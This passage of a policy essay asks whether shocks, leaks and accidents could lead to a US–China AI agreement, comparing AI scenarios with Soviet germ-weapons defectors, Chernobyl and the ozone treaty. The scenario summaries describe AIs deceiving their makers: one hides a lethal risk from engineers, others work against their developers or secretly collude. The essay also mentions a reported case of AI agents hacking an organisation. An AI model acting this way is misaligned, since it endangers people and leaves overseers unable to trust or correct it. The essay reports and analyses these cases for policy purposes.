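Kokotajlo has accepted one criticism of the plot, telling Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. That would weaken the analysts' warning that keeps officials from acting alone. Regulating first could give China part of what it wants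 before it concedes anything, but a working American system would make an offer to Beijing more credible.

### Having a plan ready for the crisis

Alexander defends the project with an idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready when one comes will shape what follows. On this view, low odds today are no reason to withhold a plan. Mowshowitz offers the Covid pandemic as an example. In January 2020 few people would have believed in lockdowns lasting months or trillions of dollars in cash payments, but both soon happened. He adds that more planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable, even while most people dismissed it.

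During the pandemic, frightened governments quickly abandoned their usual limits, but mostly through decisions that each could make alone. A deal with China requires two governments to change course together. A crisis also favours whichever plan is ready, which may be a plan for sabotage. In AI 2027, the Pentagon has a plan to attack Chinese datacentres long before there is a treaty that both sides trust.

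The case for preparation is strongest for equipment. Alexander says the devices the two countries would use to monitor each other's datacentres would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists much of this work as not started or not on track. If alarm fades within months, as it often does, a government without the devices would have to rely on declarations and visiting inspectors. Larsen's team designed the deal's crude first year with this in mind, and its pause on training needs much less new technology than the later rules.

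Some supporters of a slowdown think Plan A is the wrong plan to have ready. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that if political will suddenly appeared, the world would need to restrict publishing AI research, because a new algorithm could make large datacentres unnecessary. Plan A would instead open research to everyone. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to harsher measures if the will for them existed and someone could reduce their drawbacks.

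Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes that people who disagree about AI agree in advance on which events should make everyone more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or a "super-pandemic". Sceptics could sign because they expect none of these events to happen, and people worried about AI could sign because they expect some will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how many former red lines companies and governments have already crossed.

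### The same shocks under other presidents

AI 2040 also contains shorter stories in which the winner of the 2028 election chooses differently. They share the same two years of shocks, so they come close to an experiment in which only the American decision varies.

Under Plan S, a new president announces, "We do not need to build god", and seeks a worldwide halt. China agrees, and by the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A, but fears it would collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race.

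In Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push hard for a deal. The negotiations fail because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its datacentres. The leading American company pauses briefly, but competitors catch up and the race resumes. In Plan B, the president merges the main American laboratories into one project and treats countries that stay out as adversaries. The United States also refuses to consider foreign inspectors in this scenario, and by 2031 it is choosing between handing control to AIs and escalating towards war.

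The same shocks therefore lead to two agreements, one failed negotiation and a campaign of sabotage. A fifth president races. In these stories, the presidents who get a deal are the ones willing to admit inspectors, and neither the shocks nor the election determines which presidents those are.

### A fatal accident that changes only domestic law

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives a more concrete example of demonstrated danger. In mid-2027 a hospital network asks an AI called Neuro-2 to update software for dispensing medication. To make the program faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. Neuro-2's developer finds in the records that the AI knew about the risk and did not tell the engineers.

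This is close to an ideal warning shot, with identifiable victims and written evidence of what the AI knew. It sets off protests in several states. Congress orders AI companies to submit their best models for national security tests and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI, but nobody approaches China.

The United States first seriously considers a joint pause in late October, after a leaked memo and a week of tests suggest that OpenBrain's Agent-4 is probably working against its makers. The president shuts it down, and the government starts funding verification technology. Chinese officials read the published results with help from their own AI, which is secretly allied with Agent-4. Many of them conclude that Washington got rid of the system because it would not serve American dominance. By early November, American intelligence has found that China is ahead,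 and the president's priority is to catch up.

A treaty eventually follows, but a superintelligence enforces it, and two misaligned AIs receive large shares of the resources of space. As in AI 2027, the evidence of danger reaches the rival government through a corrupted channel or one it has reason to distrust.

### Agreements without a trigger

Some publications leave out the question of what brings governments to negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025), is a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. It is written for governments that have already recognised the danger. MIRI's *Summary* presents the race as a coordination problem in which nobody benefits from building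 machines that go rogue. That is a sensible starting point for drafting treaty articles, but in most of the AI scenarios governments get stuck before they reach it.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also published five scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, each with two endings. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits around 2026, American investment stalls, and smaller, cheaper models spread instead. Fear of superintelligence drives the American scenarios, but people in "Plateau" would have little reason for it, and a treaty to limit superintelligence would restrict very little.

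### The scenarios side by side

The table counts months from the event that comes closest to setting off the deal. For AI 2040, that event is the November 2028 election, because the earlier shocks have no single date.

| Scenario | What sets off the deal | Who moves first | Months from trigger to deal | Depth of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | AIs offer a means of enforcement that both governments believe in; the memo leaked nine months earlier | China's AI, secretly | Less than 1 | Limit |
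| AI 2027, race ending | An arms race that the AIs encouraged | The AIs on both sides | About 12 or more | Limit |
| AI 2040, Plan A | Repeated shocks, then an election about AI | The US president | 2 to 13 | Limit |
| AI 2040, Plan S | The same | The US president | At most 25 | Limit (a halt) |
| AI 2040, Plan C | The same | The US president | No deal | Talks |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | A fatal accident, then a leaked memo and tests | The United States considers a pause | More than 4 after the accident | Limit |
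| MIRI's draft agreement | None; governments already see the danger | A US–Chinese coalition | Not applicable | Limit |
| CFG's "Plateau" | None; AI stalls | Nobody | No deal | None |

Rival powers in these scenarios most often negotiate because AI has been shown to be dangerous. In both AI 2027 and AI 2040, China's fear of losing is also a reason. Public anger matters most in AI 2040, where it has its effect through a scheduled election. Leaks change US policy but never produce a deal by themselves. Only one crisis close to war leads to a deal, and AIs helped create it.

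AI 2040 describes enormous spending on the race, which Kokotajlo cites as a reason why AI would dominate an election, but neither government negotiates to save money. Confidence-building measures are not among the triggers either. Friedman thinks a credible scenario would begin with hotlines, notifications and limited inspections of civilian datacentres, and would treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint.

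## Soviet germ-weapons defectors and the talks that followed

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip. Within 15 months, the Soviet government had let American and British experts into laboratories whose real purpose it had hidden for almost two decades. This is the closest historical match for a leak that brings a rival power to negotiate. Pasechnik's institute belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Soviet Union had set up in 1973 to develop germ weapons. He told Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, that he was disgusted by his work on antibiotic-resistant plague and wanted to help stop it.

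The work broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Britain's draft of the treaty had also banned research and provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union took both out. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, including reserve plants that could together begin producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to.

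Western governments already suspected much of this. An anthrax outbreak downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk had alarmed them in 1979, and from 1984 the US government reported a violation every year. But they had no witness. Christopher Davis, who debriefed Pasechnik for British defence intelligence, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that analysts had "quite a lot of the bones" but little detail about weapons. The British inspector David Kelly, writing in the Verification Yearbook (2002), says only the defection made the intelligence credible enough for senior policymakers to act. Pasechnik's defection therefore mainly made Western leaders more certain of what they suspected, and meant the Kremlin had to assume they knew more.

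### Why London and Washington kept it quiet

President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not raise it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reconstructs what came next from the papers of a Communist Party official who worked on arms control. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors privately delivered a joint protest in Moscow. A few days later Secretary of State James Baker raised the subject with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze in a limousine, with only two interpreters present. In slides on the programme's history, CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland research centre, paraphrases the Western message as "We don't want any public discussion. Let's settle quietly."

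Both governments had a lot to lose by going public. Gorbachev was accepting German reunification and deep cuts in nuclear and conventional arms while his hold on power weakened, and neither government wanted to weaken him further. A scandal would also have let opponents of the new arms treaties readily argue that Moscow had cheated on an old one. The secrecy long outlasted the Soviet Union. No British newspaper or magazine named Pasechnik until January 1993, and the Foreign Office briefing on germ weapons for Margaret Thatcher's visit to Moscow in June 1990 (FCO, *Prime Minister's Visit to the Soviet Union*, 2016) stayed closed for 26 years.

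Because the matter stayed private, Gorbachev could invite Western experts to Biopreparat's sites later in 1990 without conceding anything in public, but he could also lie with little consequence. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British figures pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme, without success. In August 1990 Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Documents that Hoffman published show that Shevardnadze knew about the concealment. Years later, in an interview for Frontline's *James Baker*, Baker still believed that the military had hidden the programme from Shevardnadze.

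The Soviet documents also show that the defection had started an argument in Moscow before any Western government said anything. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all the earlier Soviet denials. The ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

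A newspaper leak would have deprived both sides of this private channel. After a leak, the accused government has to answer in public, where an admission is most humiliating, and the accuser's own legislature may treat any compromise as weakness. But the fifteen failed approaches suggest that a government can keep denying a private accusation more or less indefinitely. I expect publicity to make a quick, face-saving concession less likely and a long lie harder to sustain. The Soviet case contains some evidence for both effects.

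### From the first visits to Yeltsin's admission

The first inspectors arrived in January 1991. Long negotiations over access, vaccinations and the length of each visit had given their hosts time to clean up. They saw four institutes in two weeks. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine. Davis and his colleagues entered a steel chamber that they suspected Biopreparat had used to test how explosions spread germs. The light did not work, and when a colleague passed Davis a torch, one of the hosts grabbed it and would not let go. The hosts said workmen had dented the door with a hammer. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technicians said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

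The Russian position changed after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin told Baker privately that Moscow had been violating the convention. In public he spoke only of "a lag in implementing" it, but in April he issued a decree banning the work. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) describes a form of pressure that Gorbachev had hardly faced. The US Senate had made funding for dismantling Russian strategic weapons conditional on the American president certifying that Moscow was moving towards compliance with its arms agreements. Yeltsin needed Western help, and he had no earlier denials of his own to defend.

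Another leak led to the Trilateral Statement. A further defector from Pasechnik's old institute reported that the work was continuing. In August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and his American counterpart, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister. In the letter, which Urban obtained, they warned that parts of the programme were going on "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". About three weeks later Russia, Britain and the United States issued the statement. Its text, in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), commits Russia to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews, and provides for return visits to the West. The three governments left access to military sites to a working group.

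Ken Alibek, the best known of the defectors, defected too late to have prompted Yeltsin's admission. He was Biopreparat's first deputy chief and had personally taken its false reply to the Western protest over to the Foreign Ministry, where a deputy minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." CISSM dates his defection to the autumn of 1992 and credits the other defector with bringing about the September meeting. Alibek's information helped Western governments plan and interpret the visits that followed, and he confirmed that the hosts had deceived the inspectors in 1991.

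Pasechnik's defection preceded the Western protest and Gorbachev's invitation, which was the first time Moscow accepted something it had refused. Its connection with the events of 1992 is looser. Leitenberg argues that a well-placed defector exposed the programme, not the arms treaties of the Gorbachev years or the Soviet collapse. That seems right about the exposure, but Gorbachev faced much the same evidence for over a year and admitted nothing, so the eventual admission probably also required a new leader and financial pressure. Some of the dismantling had an older cause. The Politburo, which expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors, had been discussing the destruction of its stockpiles since November 1986.

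### Why the inspections stopped

American and British teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they found signs of past weapons work, such as aerosol test chambers and large-scale production in hardened buildings. Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. Kelly regards this reciprocity as the first step in eroding Western confidence, because it let Moscow turn an inquiry about its own violation into a dispute about all sides' laboratories. He also thinks it kept the process going, because Russian institute directors found it easier to admit foreigners if their own side could demand the same access.

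Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed to the visits only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying compliance with the convention, partly because of the industry's anger over the visits. Private companies also own most of the important AI laboratories, so a government that demands to inspect its rival's datacentres may face opposition from its own companies.

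The Russian military never opened its germ laboratories. Its negotiators wanted definitions and procedures settled first, and then demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to visits that August, but they did not take place. The talks ended after the Russian foreign minister sent a letter in April 1996 that Washington did not answer.

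The talks added a confidence measure, which lasted less than four years, to a limit that had existed on paper since 1975. The result had some lasting value. Western aid later helped convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian research and commerce, and Leitenberg concludes that the weapons did not spread to other countries. Kelly adds that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places inspectors saw, but they did not establish whether Russia had stopped its weapons work.

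### Four other leaks

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents showing that Soviet spies were collecting atomic secrets. The Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, told the American and British leaders but otherwise kept the affair secret until an American broadcaster revealed it in February 1946. No talks with Moscow about spying followed. The three leaders had already called for international control of atomic energy, the idea behind the failed Baruch Plan. The scandal mostly helped those in Washington who wanted to share less atomic information.

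In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs from inside it. The *Sunday Times* concluded that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 warheads. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him, and he served 18 years in prison. The United States, the government with the most influence over Israel, had known the outline of the programme since the 1960s and chose not to press Israel about it. Israel and several Arab states did start arms-control talks in 1992, but those grew out of the Gulf War and the Madrid peace conference. The talks broke down in 1995, largely because Israel would not put its nuclear weapons on the agenda.

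In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germ agents, under pressure from United Nations inspectors who had traced its purchases of growth medium for bacteria. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Within two weeks Iraq had led the inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with germ agents. Kelly writes that officials in both Iraq and the Soviet Union denied everything until a significant defector came forward and then made a partial admission, but Iraq's July admission came before Kamel fled. Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its old weapons in 1991. The transcript of his interview stayed secret until early 2003, a few weeks before the American invasion.

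The exposure of Natanz went differently because it was public from the first day. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003 and found centrifuges for enriching uranium. In October the British, French and German foreign ministers travelled to Tehran, where Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and accept tougher inspections. American troops had invaded neighbouring Iraq in the meantime, so the leak alone does not explain Iran's agreement. The suspension was voluntary, and Iran resumed enrichment early in 2006.

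| Leak | Who learned what | Existing obligation | Did talks follow? | Depth of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gouzenko, 1945 | Canada and its allies learned of Soviet atomic spying | None | No | None |
| Vanunu, 1986 | The world's public learned the scale of Israel's nuclear arsenal | None; Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | None |
| Pasechnik, 1989 | Britain and the United States learned of a hidden germ-weapons programme | Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, after about seven months | Confidence measure |
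| Kamel, 1995 | UN inspectors learned how much Iraq had concealed | Ceasefire terms of 1991 | Inspections were already under way | Better enforcement of an existing limit |
| Natanz, 2002 | The world's public learned of a secret enrichment site | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, after about 14 months | Voluntary suspension |

The three leaks that produced results all showed a government evading a rule it had already accepted. The accusers could cite that rule and, in the Iranian case, threaten referral to the Security Council. Five cases are too few to establish a law, but they suggest that leaks are better at enforcing old limits than at creating new ones. The United States and China have no binding limit on AI development, so a defector could not show that either was breaking one. If a Chinese engineer told Washington about a secret project to build superintelligence, the most likely precedent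 would be Gouzenko, whose disclosures led to more secrecy and no deal.

### Leaks about one's own country

Pasechnik told a foreign government about his own country's cheating, and that government could press Moscow to stop. The whistleblower in AI 2027 tells an American newspaper about an American project, so the pressure falls on the government that is ahead in the race. In the bargaining model, this makes racing less attractive to the leader. The leak also gives the rival evidence about the leader's AI, which the rival has some reason to believe because the company would have preferred to hide it. The rival may then become more frightened or more hopeful of winning, depending on what is in the memo.

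Disclosures of this kind have seldom led to an international limit. In September 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov co-wrote a newspaper article revealing that his country had secretly developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichoks. The Russian authorities arrested him and dropped the case in 1994. Diplomats in Geneva had just finished the text of a treaty banning chemical weapons when the article appeared, but governments signed the treaty in January 1993 without reopening it. They added Novichoks to its lists of controlled chemicals only in 2019, after attackers had used one in England.

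Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance look more like the fictional leak. Allies were furious to learn that the United States had been spying on them. Congress ended one large domestic programme in 2015, and Brazil and Germany sponsored a non-binding United Nations resolution on privacy, but no government accepted a binding limit on spying abroad.

The germ-weapons treaty itself comes closest to a success. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army denied responsibility until a senator's office released a military document showing that it had just tested nerve gas there. A television documentary followed early in 1969, members of Congress asked what else the Army was making, and that spring the Nixon administration started a review of chemical and biological weapons. In November Nixon renounced germ weapons. The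 United States had opposed a separate treaty on them in 1967 and 1968, but it now supported the British draft, which had become the convention by 1972.

This sequence runs from an embarrassing disclosure at home to a binding international limit, but it supports the scenario less than it seems to. The scandal concerned chemical weapons, and Nixon kept most of those. Britain had proposed its treaty before both the television documentary and the review. Nixon's advisers also thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for germ weapons, although Davis insists that the American programme was highly successful and that Nixon ended it at its peak. An American president today would find it much harder to believe that the country could do without superintelligence.

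The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty. It changed its position in 1971 and approved the secret expansion of its own programme later that year. The possible motives CISSM lists include the chance of a unilateral advantage now that the Americans had stopped, and scientists' competition for research money. Opponents of a slowdown in AI 2027 fear a similar sequence, in which public pressure stops one country, a treaty without inspections follows, and the rival carries on in secret.

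### AI insiders in 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, the company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They fear that the company's statements about their dismissals discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

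*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports Korbak's statement that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July incident in which its AI agents hacked another organisation. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders have no good way to settle the dispute.

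An evaluator can test an AI company insider's story against other evidence before anyone acts on it, roughly as Pasechnik's debriefers did for Western governments. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. But METR can't impose anything on OpenAI, much less on a foreign government, and it depends on the company for access. If employees become afraid to speak to evaluators, a worried one may think the only options are to stay silent or go to a journalist.

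The law offers some other routes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not list newspapers or evaluators like METR among those recipients. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect reports to regulators and Congress. European Union law can also protect someone who goes to the press if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

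An American employee who follows the Californian law will therefore usually give the information to a government before the public hears it. That government could then raise the danger privately with Beijing, much as Britain and the United States approached Moscow in 1990. But the fault would be in the leading American AI project, so the government might prefer to fix it without telling a rival.

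Even a much broader warning might change only American policy. Suppose many employees at several American AI companies said publicly that their strongest internal models were unsafe to release. The companies could delay those releases or stop training, and Congress could pass new safety rules, all without an agreement with China.

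## Chernobyl, the ozone hole and agreements made after a danger is shown

The Soviet government hid its germ-weapons programme for almost two decades but the explosion at Chernobyl for less than three days. The reactor blew up early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. Moscow announced the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. Scenarios in which a frightening AI incident leads to a deal assume that something similar could happen again.

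### Two treaties in five months

Soviet leaders were badly informed at first. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a National Security Archive collection of documents with commentary, the first official report to the Politburo said that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 a.m. and that the nearby city did not need to be evacuated.

On 5 May the leaders of the seven largest Western economies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents. Gorbachev took up the idea nine days later, in his first public remarks on the disaster. In a cable now in the Reagan Library's *Chernobyl' Update* (1986), American diplomats in Moscow listed four proposals from his speech, including an international safety regime with a system for notifying other countries. The White House replied the same day in a statement, also held by the Reagan Library, that rejected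 his charges against the West but said his safety proposals deserved "the most serious consideration".

The IAEA's board ordered work on both treaties on 21 May, as the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. Government experts wrote them in four weeks that summer. They could work quickly because the Soviet Union and the Western powers already belonged to the agency, which had issued voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985.

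The first treaty, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), requires a country to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that may be affected of an accident whose radiation could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Under the second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each state decides whether it can help after an accident and on what terms.

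Neither treaty limits what a country may build. The notification treaty lists reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and transport, but not nuclear weapons. States "may" notify each other of accidents outside its scope. They can also opt out of binding arbitration, as Bulgaria did on the day the treaty opened for signature. *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended extending the notification duty to lesser incidents and standardising safety rules.

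Gorbachev had asked for more in his *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev, General Secretary of the Central Committee* (1986) to the IAEA's director, Hans Blix. He suggested international checks on reactor safety "where appropriate", common radiation limits and an emergency fund. But he was less willing to shut down reactors at home. In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), which his aide Anatoly Chernyaev took on 3 July, Gorbachev says that reactors of the Chernobyl type "should be banned". An official then tells him that 40% of Soviet nuclear stations use that type. Gorbachev later calls a proposal to shut some of them down "not serious". The last reactor at Chernobyl itself ran until December 2000.

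Chernobyl, the most famous nuclear accident in history, led to an agreement no deeper than a confidence-building measure. A treaty on reactor safety followed in 1994, but it sets no detailed technical standards.

### Did the accident change Gorbachev's view of nuclear war?

In his speech of 14 May, Gorbachev extended the Soviet pause in nuclear testing until 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join it. A Western diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that the link with Chernobyl was "a rather naked attempt" at propaganda (*Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*).

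Gorbachev drew the same comparison in private. *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986* (Chernyaev, 1986) records him warning that another accident or two like this one would hurt the country more than "a total nuclear war". By then the Soviet Union had lost 1.8 billion roubles of production and spent about 2 billion on the site. In July he described the accident as "close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction". Most of that meeting was about which ministry to blame, but the comparison was evidently on his mind.

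His later recollections are consistent with this. Gorbachev (2006) wrote in a newspaper article that Chernobyl "opened my eyes like nothing else", and that a single SS-18 missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. The same article is also a reason to treat memoirs with care. In it he denies that the Politburo concealed anything, but the secret minutes show that by 8 May the Health Ministry had raised the permitted exposure to radiation tenfold. In August Soviet officials recommended mixing contaminated meat into sausages at a ratio of one part to ten.

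The dates also count against the idea that Chernobyl converted Gorbachev to disarmament. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and on 15 January 1986 published a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, both before the accident. He himself cites that plan to reject the theory that clean-up costs ended the arms race.

In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the historian Vladislav Zubok gives the Chernobyl accident a large but secondary role in Soviet disarmament. He writes that Gorbachev was still hesitating between abolishing nuclear weapons and the older Soviet insistence on parity when Chernobyl "forced his hand." Before the accident, Gorbachev and his advisers saw disarmament mainly as a way to improve relations with the West and make room for reforms at home. Afterwards they also saw it as a moral duty. Zubok credits this new determination for a real concession in September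 1986, when Moscow accepted inspections of conventional forces on its own territory, which later helped make the 1987 missile treaty workable. But he judges Gorbachev's reform agenda "by far" the more decisive cause.

The documents suggest that Chernobyl sped up Gorbachev, who was already moving toward negotiation. It might have done much less to change a leader who didn't already want to negotiate. It also frightened only one of the two rivals. The United States never joined the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, and Moscow resumed testing in February 1987. Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet affairs on Reagan's staff, called the Soviet handling of the accident a "PR fiasco". He advised against exploiting it too openly, but saw ways to "capitalize on this indirectly".

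### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went much further than the nuclear accident treaties. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. These chemicals were common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had worked out that CFCs could break down the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the mid-1970s. American satellite data soon showed a hole the size of a continent.

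The negotiators who agreed limits on CFCs largely set the ozone hole aside. Governments had signed a framework agreement on ozone, without limits, two months before the British paper appeared. When they negotiated the limits, nobody knew what had caused the hole. Existing models had not predicted it, and some scientists blamed air currents or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that the delegates had worked from forecasts of gradual global ozone loss. The strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible came from research flights over Antarctica in the weeks around the signing, too late to shape the text.

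The hole may still have influenced the delegates. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues that it made them more willing to act before the science was complete, even though they officially ignored the hole. Its effect on later decisions is easier to trace. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were mainly responsible for the hole and that ozone was also thinning over the populated north. Within days DuPont, the world's largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

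Industry had begun to soften its opposition to regulation before the treaty. In 1986 the main American trade group accepted international limits on the growth of production, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. American companies already faced the prospect of stricter rules at home and did not want European competitors to escape them. The substitutes were not ready to sell in 1987, contrary to some accounts, but the companies knew roughly how to make them and expected to profit.

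The cuts also cost little compared with the harm. By the Environmental Protection Agency's figures, the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because it would prevent so many cancers. In the bargaining model, this amounts to a race with no prize, since nobody feared that a rival with more CFCs could dictate terms to the world. A government that kept making them gained a small commercial advantage, and the treaty took much of that away by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The hardest disputes were between the United States and its European allies. The Soviet Union signed after it asked for and received an exception for factories in its current five-year plan.

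### Sverdlovsk, where denial worked

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Livestock died in villages up to 50 kilometres downwind. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and officials blamed the deaths on infected meat.

Reports from emigrants had reached the West by early 1980. In March, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Moscow again blamed contaminated meat, and the conference ended without finding a violation. Under the treaty, members could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the same story in the United States and persuaded several prominent scientists. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. The biologist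 Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped the victims and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

The leak led to no new limit. In September 1986, the same month as the nuclear accident treaties, members of the convention agreed to exchange information about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but the exchange was voluntary in practice and the Soviet programme continued. That July, Gorbachev had told the Politburo to keep nothing about Chernobyl secret unless it was "a specifically military issue", and he evidently applied the same exception to biological weapons.

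Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl were both accidents at Soviet sites that released a cloud into the wind, and officials lied about both. But the anthrax spores from Sverdlovsk came down inside the Soviet Union, while Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl. Sverdlovsk also happened under Brezhnev, shortly before the invasion of Afghanistan ruined relations with the West, and telling the truth about it would have exposed an illegal weapons programme. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

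### What made the evidence effective

Evidence led to agreements when the harm crossed borders, the responsible party could not plausibly deny it, and governments could afford the remedy. Two other nuclear accidents help to test this. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 changed American regulation but released little radiation. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, Switzerland proposed a binding duty to upgrade old reactors. The upgrades would have been expensive, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration.

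| Event | Harm in other countries | Room for denial | Remedy under discussion | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Little | Better training and national rules | No treaty |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None | Wide until 1992 | Ending a secret weapons programme | Exchange of information, seven years later |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide | Little after 1987 | Substitutes for CFCs | Limit |
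| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | Little after two days | A promise to notify and help | Confidence measure |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Slight | Little | Costly upgrades to old reactors | Non-binding declaration |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Worldwide | Wide, about its origin | Sharing samples, vaccines and data | Treaty text in 2025, without the United States |

The burden a remedy places on governments seems to determine how much they agree to. After Chernobyl, they accepted the least burdensome proposals on Gorbachev's list and did not adopt the rest. Only the ozone case produced a binding limit, and that limit imposed little burden and gave no rival an advantage.

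### How evidence of misalignment would score

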